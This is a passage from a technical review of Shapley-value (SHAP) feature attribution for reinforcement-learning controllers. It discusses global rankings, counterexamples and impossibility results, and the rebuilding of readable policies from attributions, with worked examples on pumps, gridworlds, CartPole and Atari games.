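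An average return can also hide what happens in single episodes. The Swimmer robot has to move its rear joint to the opposite side from its front tip. Without the tip's angle, the agent still receives the tip's angular velocity, but this is zero at both ends of the swing, so the agent has to guess which side the tip is on. If it guesses correctly, the robot swims well. Otherwise, the robot stops moving. The returns therefore fall into two groups, and the average is not typical of either.

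Engelhardt and colleagues also warn against reading changes in importance from a plot of SHAP values over time. In Swimmer, the contribution of the tip's sideways velocity to one joint's torque jumps sharply between positive and negative, but the feature stays important throughout. The torque jumps at the same moments, and since the contributions have to add up to it, any large contribution is likely to jump too. Similarly, when the pump's tank goes from comfortable to low while power is cheap, the tank level's contribution to Q(run) goes from 7 to −7 without changing in size.

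### Ranking features by the return they earn

The outcome game offers a way to build the effect on performance into the ranking itself. Beechey and colleagues defined a global version in 2023. For each coalition, it hides the other features in every state the controller enters, and not only in the state being explained:

$$v_{\text{global}}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_K}\left[G_t \mid S_t = s\right].$$

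Here $\pi_K$ is the policy that chooses actions using only the features in $K$. A feature's global score is its Shapley value in this game, averaged over the states the original controller visits.

In Gridworld-B, the scores are 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$. By efficiency, they add up to the average return that the controller gains from observing its position, about 2.07 points. The ranking is the opposite of the one by mean absolute contribution to predicted return, which was 0.34 for $x$ and 0.73 for $y$. The horizontal coordinate distinguishes square 1, where the controller should go east, from the squares where it should go north. The vertical coordinate is a better indicator of how close the goal is, which helps to predict the return but seldom changes the best move.

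These averages can be nonzero because the starting point differs from state to state. Acting without information lowers the return a lot in square 1 and little in square 4. The scores can therefore keep their signs, which is useful because information can do harm. With neither coordinate, a controller in square 2 moves north with probability 6/7, and its expected return is 6.83 if it lacks the coordinates only in that square. Knowing only $y$ lowers the probability of moving north to 2/3 and the return to 6.5, since square 1 is in the same row. A ranking based on absolute values would count this harm as importance.

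For the pump, averaging the single-state outcome contributions gives 1 for the power price and 0 for the tank level, which agrees with the removal test. However, Beechey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it remains unclear whether such averages give useful insight. The global version in Gridworld-B is only one small example with exact calculations. Engelhardt and colleagues considered using the episode return as the payoff but postponed it because of the computation required.

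### Counterexamples and impossibility results

In *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) give a theoretical argument that even exact Shapley values do not guarantee a correct ranking of features. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. They found simple classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

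A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a backup pump has a Q-value for running that depends on two independent readings:

| | Cheap power | Expensive power |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable tank | 10 | 10 |
| Low tank | 20 | −20 |

When the tank level is comfortable and power is cheap, the output is 10. It would stay at 10 at any power price as long as the tank level was comfortable. If we knew only that power was cheap, the output could be 10 or 20. The tank level is therefore relevant in this case, and the power price is irrelevant.

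The base value is 5. Knowing only the tank level gives 10, and knowing only the price gives 15. The tank level thus adds 5 if it comes first and −5 if it comes second, which average to a SHAP value of 0. The price adds 10 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 5, the entire attribution, even though it is irrelevant.

A defender of SHAP can reply that its critics are asking a different question. SHAP explains why the output is 10 instead of the average of 5, and cheap power raises the expected output when the tank level is unknown. Averaging over states also reduces the problem. The backup pump's mean absolute SHAP values are 5 for the tank level and 10 for the price, a reasonable order for a network whose output changes by 40 with the price when the tank is low. A counterexample in one state does not refute a global ranking, but it means that an operator can't use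 a SHAP value of zero to rule a feature out.

The definition of relevance works less well when the output is a Q-value, because small changes in almost any input slightly alter a neural network's output. Often, only fixing every feature guarantees the exact value, so every feature counts as relevant. The definition works better for the greedy action, which stays the same across many states. For the original pump, it makes the power price relevant and the tank level irrelevant, which agrees with the behaviour contributions.

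Explaining the action does not entirely remove the problem. Suppose a controller runs the pump whenever the tank is low or power is cheap. When the tank is low and power is expensive, the pump would run at any price. But if only the price is known, the probability of running falls from 3/4 to 1/2. SHAP averages this change of −1/4 with the zero change that the price makes once the tank level is known, so the price still receives a contribution of −1/8.

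Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva have since proposed a fix in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, which keeps the Shapley formula but changes the characteristic function, the function that assigns a value to each set of features. One such function assigns 1 to a set if knowing its features' values guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. In the backup pump example, the tank level then gets a score of 1 and the price gets 0. With this function, a relevant feature always gets a positive score, and an irrelevant one always gets 0 because adding it to a set that doesn't guarantee the output never produces one that does.

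The repair supports the view that the problem is the payoff, not Shapley's axioms. But it requires proving that an output cannot change, which is difficult for a large network. The guarantee must also hold for all possible inputs, including states the controller never enters, and a rare exception counts as much as a common one.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a broader negative result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. It covers every method that is linear and whose contributions add up to the output, including SHAP. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, such as inferring how the output responds to a change in a feature.

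A SHAP value doesn't show whether increasing a feature would raise the prediction, even when the network has only one feature. Suppose that feature is a tank level between 0 and 1, the average Q-value is 10, and the Q-value at a level of 0.6 is 13. Local accuracy requires the SHAP value to be 3, the difference between those two Q-values. It is 3 both for a network whose Q-value rises steadily with the level and for one whose Q-value peaks at 0.5 and is already falling at 0.6, but adding a little water would raise the Q-value only in the first network. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and evaluating the model directly, which here means computing the Q-value at a slightly higher level.

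This result rules out a guarantee for all networks in a rich class. It does not establish how often SHAP misleads people about the networks that training produces, which may be much smoother than the worst case. The correlations in five of the six control tasks suggest that mean absolute SHAP often ranks features better than chance. The Hopper result shows that an engineer cannot assume this for a new controller without testing it.

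### Rebuilding a policy from its attributions

If attributions contain information about how a controller acts, we should be able to use them to build a simpler controller that acts similarly. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) tried this in *From Explainability to Interpretability* with a DQN, PPO and A2C, which, like PPO, adjusts a policy directly. They used CartPole and another standard task, MountainCar, in which the controller drives an underpowered car out of a valley.

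For each CartPole controller, they collected states from 100 runs and computed the features' Shapley values in each state. The payoff was the policy's action, and not a Q-value. They sorted the resulting lists of Shapley values into as many clusters as there were actions, then looked for points about equally far from the centres of two clusters. Finally, they looked up the original states behind those points and fitted a straight boundary through them. For the CartPole DQN, the boundary is

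$$f = -0.5x - 0.687\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot{\theta} - 0.018,$$

where $x$ and $\dot{x}$ are the cart's position and velocity, and $\theta$ and $\dot{\theta}$ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The new controller pushes left if $f$ is positive and right otherwise. If the cart is centred, nothing is moving and the pole leans to the right by 0.1, then $f = -0.127$ and the controller pushes right, as it should.

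All three rebuilt CartPole controllers reached the maximum return of 500 over ten episodes. Li and colleagues report that in MountainCar, the controllers rebuilt from PPO and A2C did better than the originals, but the one rebuilt from the DQN did slightly worse. The returns of all three rebuilt controllers varied less between episodes than those of the originals.

The MountainCar formulas need checking, though. In the standard version of the task, the position lies between −1.2 and 0.6 and the speed never exceeds 0.07. The boundary formulas that Li and colleagues print for PPO and A2C are negative everywhere in that range, so both controllers would always push right, and a car that only pushes right can't get out of the valley. The printed formulas may contain errors or apply to rescaled inputs. The DQN's formula avoids this problem and amounts roughly to pushing in the direction the car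 is already moving.

The CartPole result shows that Shapley values can yield a readable controller that works. It is weak evidence that the individual values are right, because their sum is enough to identify the action. In each state, the values add up to the action minus the average action, a property called local accuracy that Li and colleagues use in their proof. With two actions, there are only two possible sums, and any other way of dividing the same sum among the features would also identify the action the policy chose. A stronger test would compare Li and colleagues' boundary with one fitted directly to the recorded states and actions, without Shapley values.

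Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended the method to two Atari games, MsPacman with 9 actions and RoadRunner with 18. They first used a network to compress the screen images into 16 features. With so many actions, the controller's action can no longer be inferred from a point's position between clusters, so they labelled each boundary state with the action the original policy takes there. They then fitted decision trees and two kinds of regression to these labelled states. The Shapley values therefore only help to choose which states to label.

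Decision trees generally performed best. The trees built from the DQN and A2C in RoadRunner, and from PPO in MsPacman, slightly outperformed the original controllers. But a rebuilt controller can score well without acting like the original. The tree built from the RoadRunner DQN agreed with it in only 54.7% of states. A logistic regression built from the MsPacman PPO agent agreed with the original in 82.9% of states but performed poorly. An engineer who wants to understand the original controller should therefore check agreement as well as return, and 54.7% is too low for the tree to explain the DQN.

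Qian and colleagues also ran a study with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. The participants saw states from MsPacman and the decision tree built from PPO, and worked out which action the tree would output. The researchers recorded their accuracy, response times and trust in the tree. This measures whether people can follow a decision tree, but the participants did not use a SHAP ranking or predict what a DQN would do. Researchers could test a ranking by showing it to only some operators and comparing how well the two groups predict the DQN's next action or the effect of a failed sensor.
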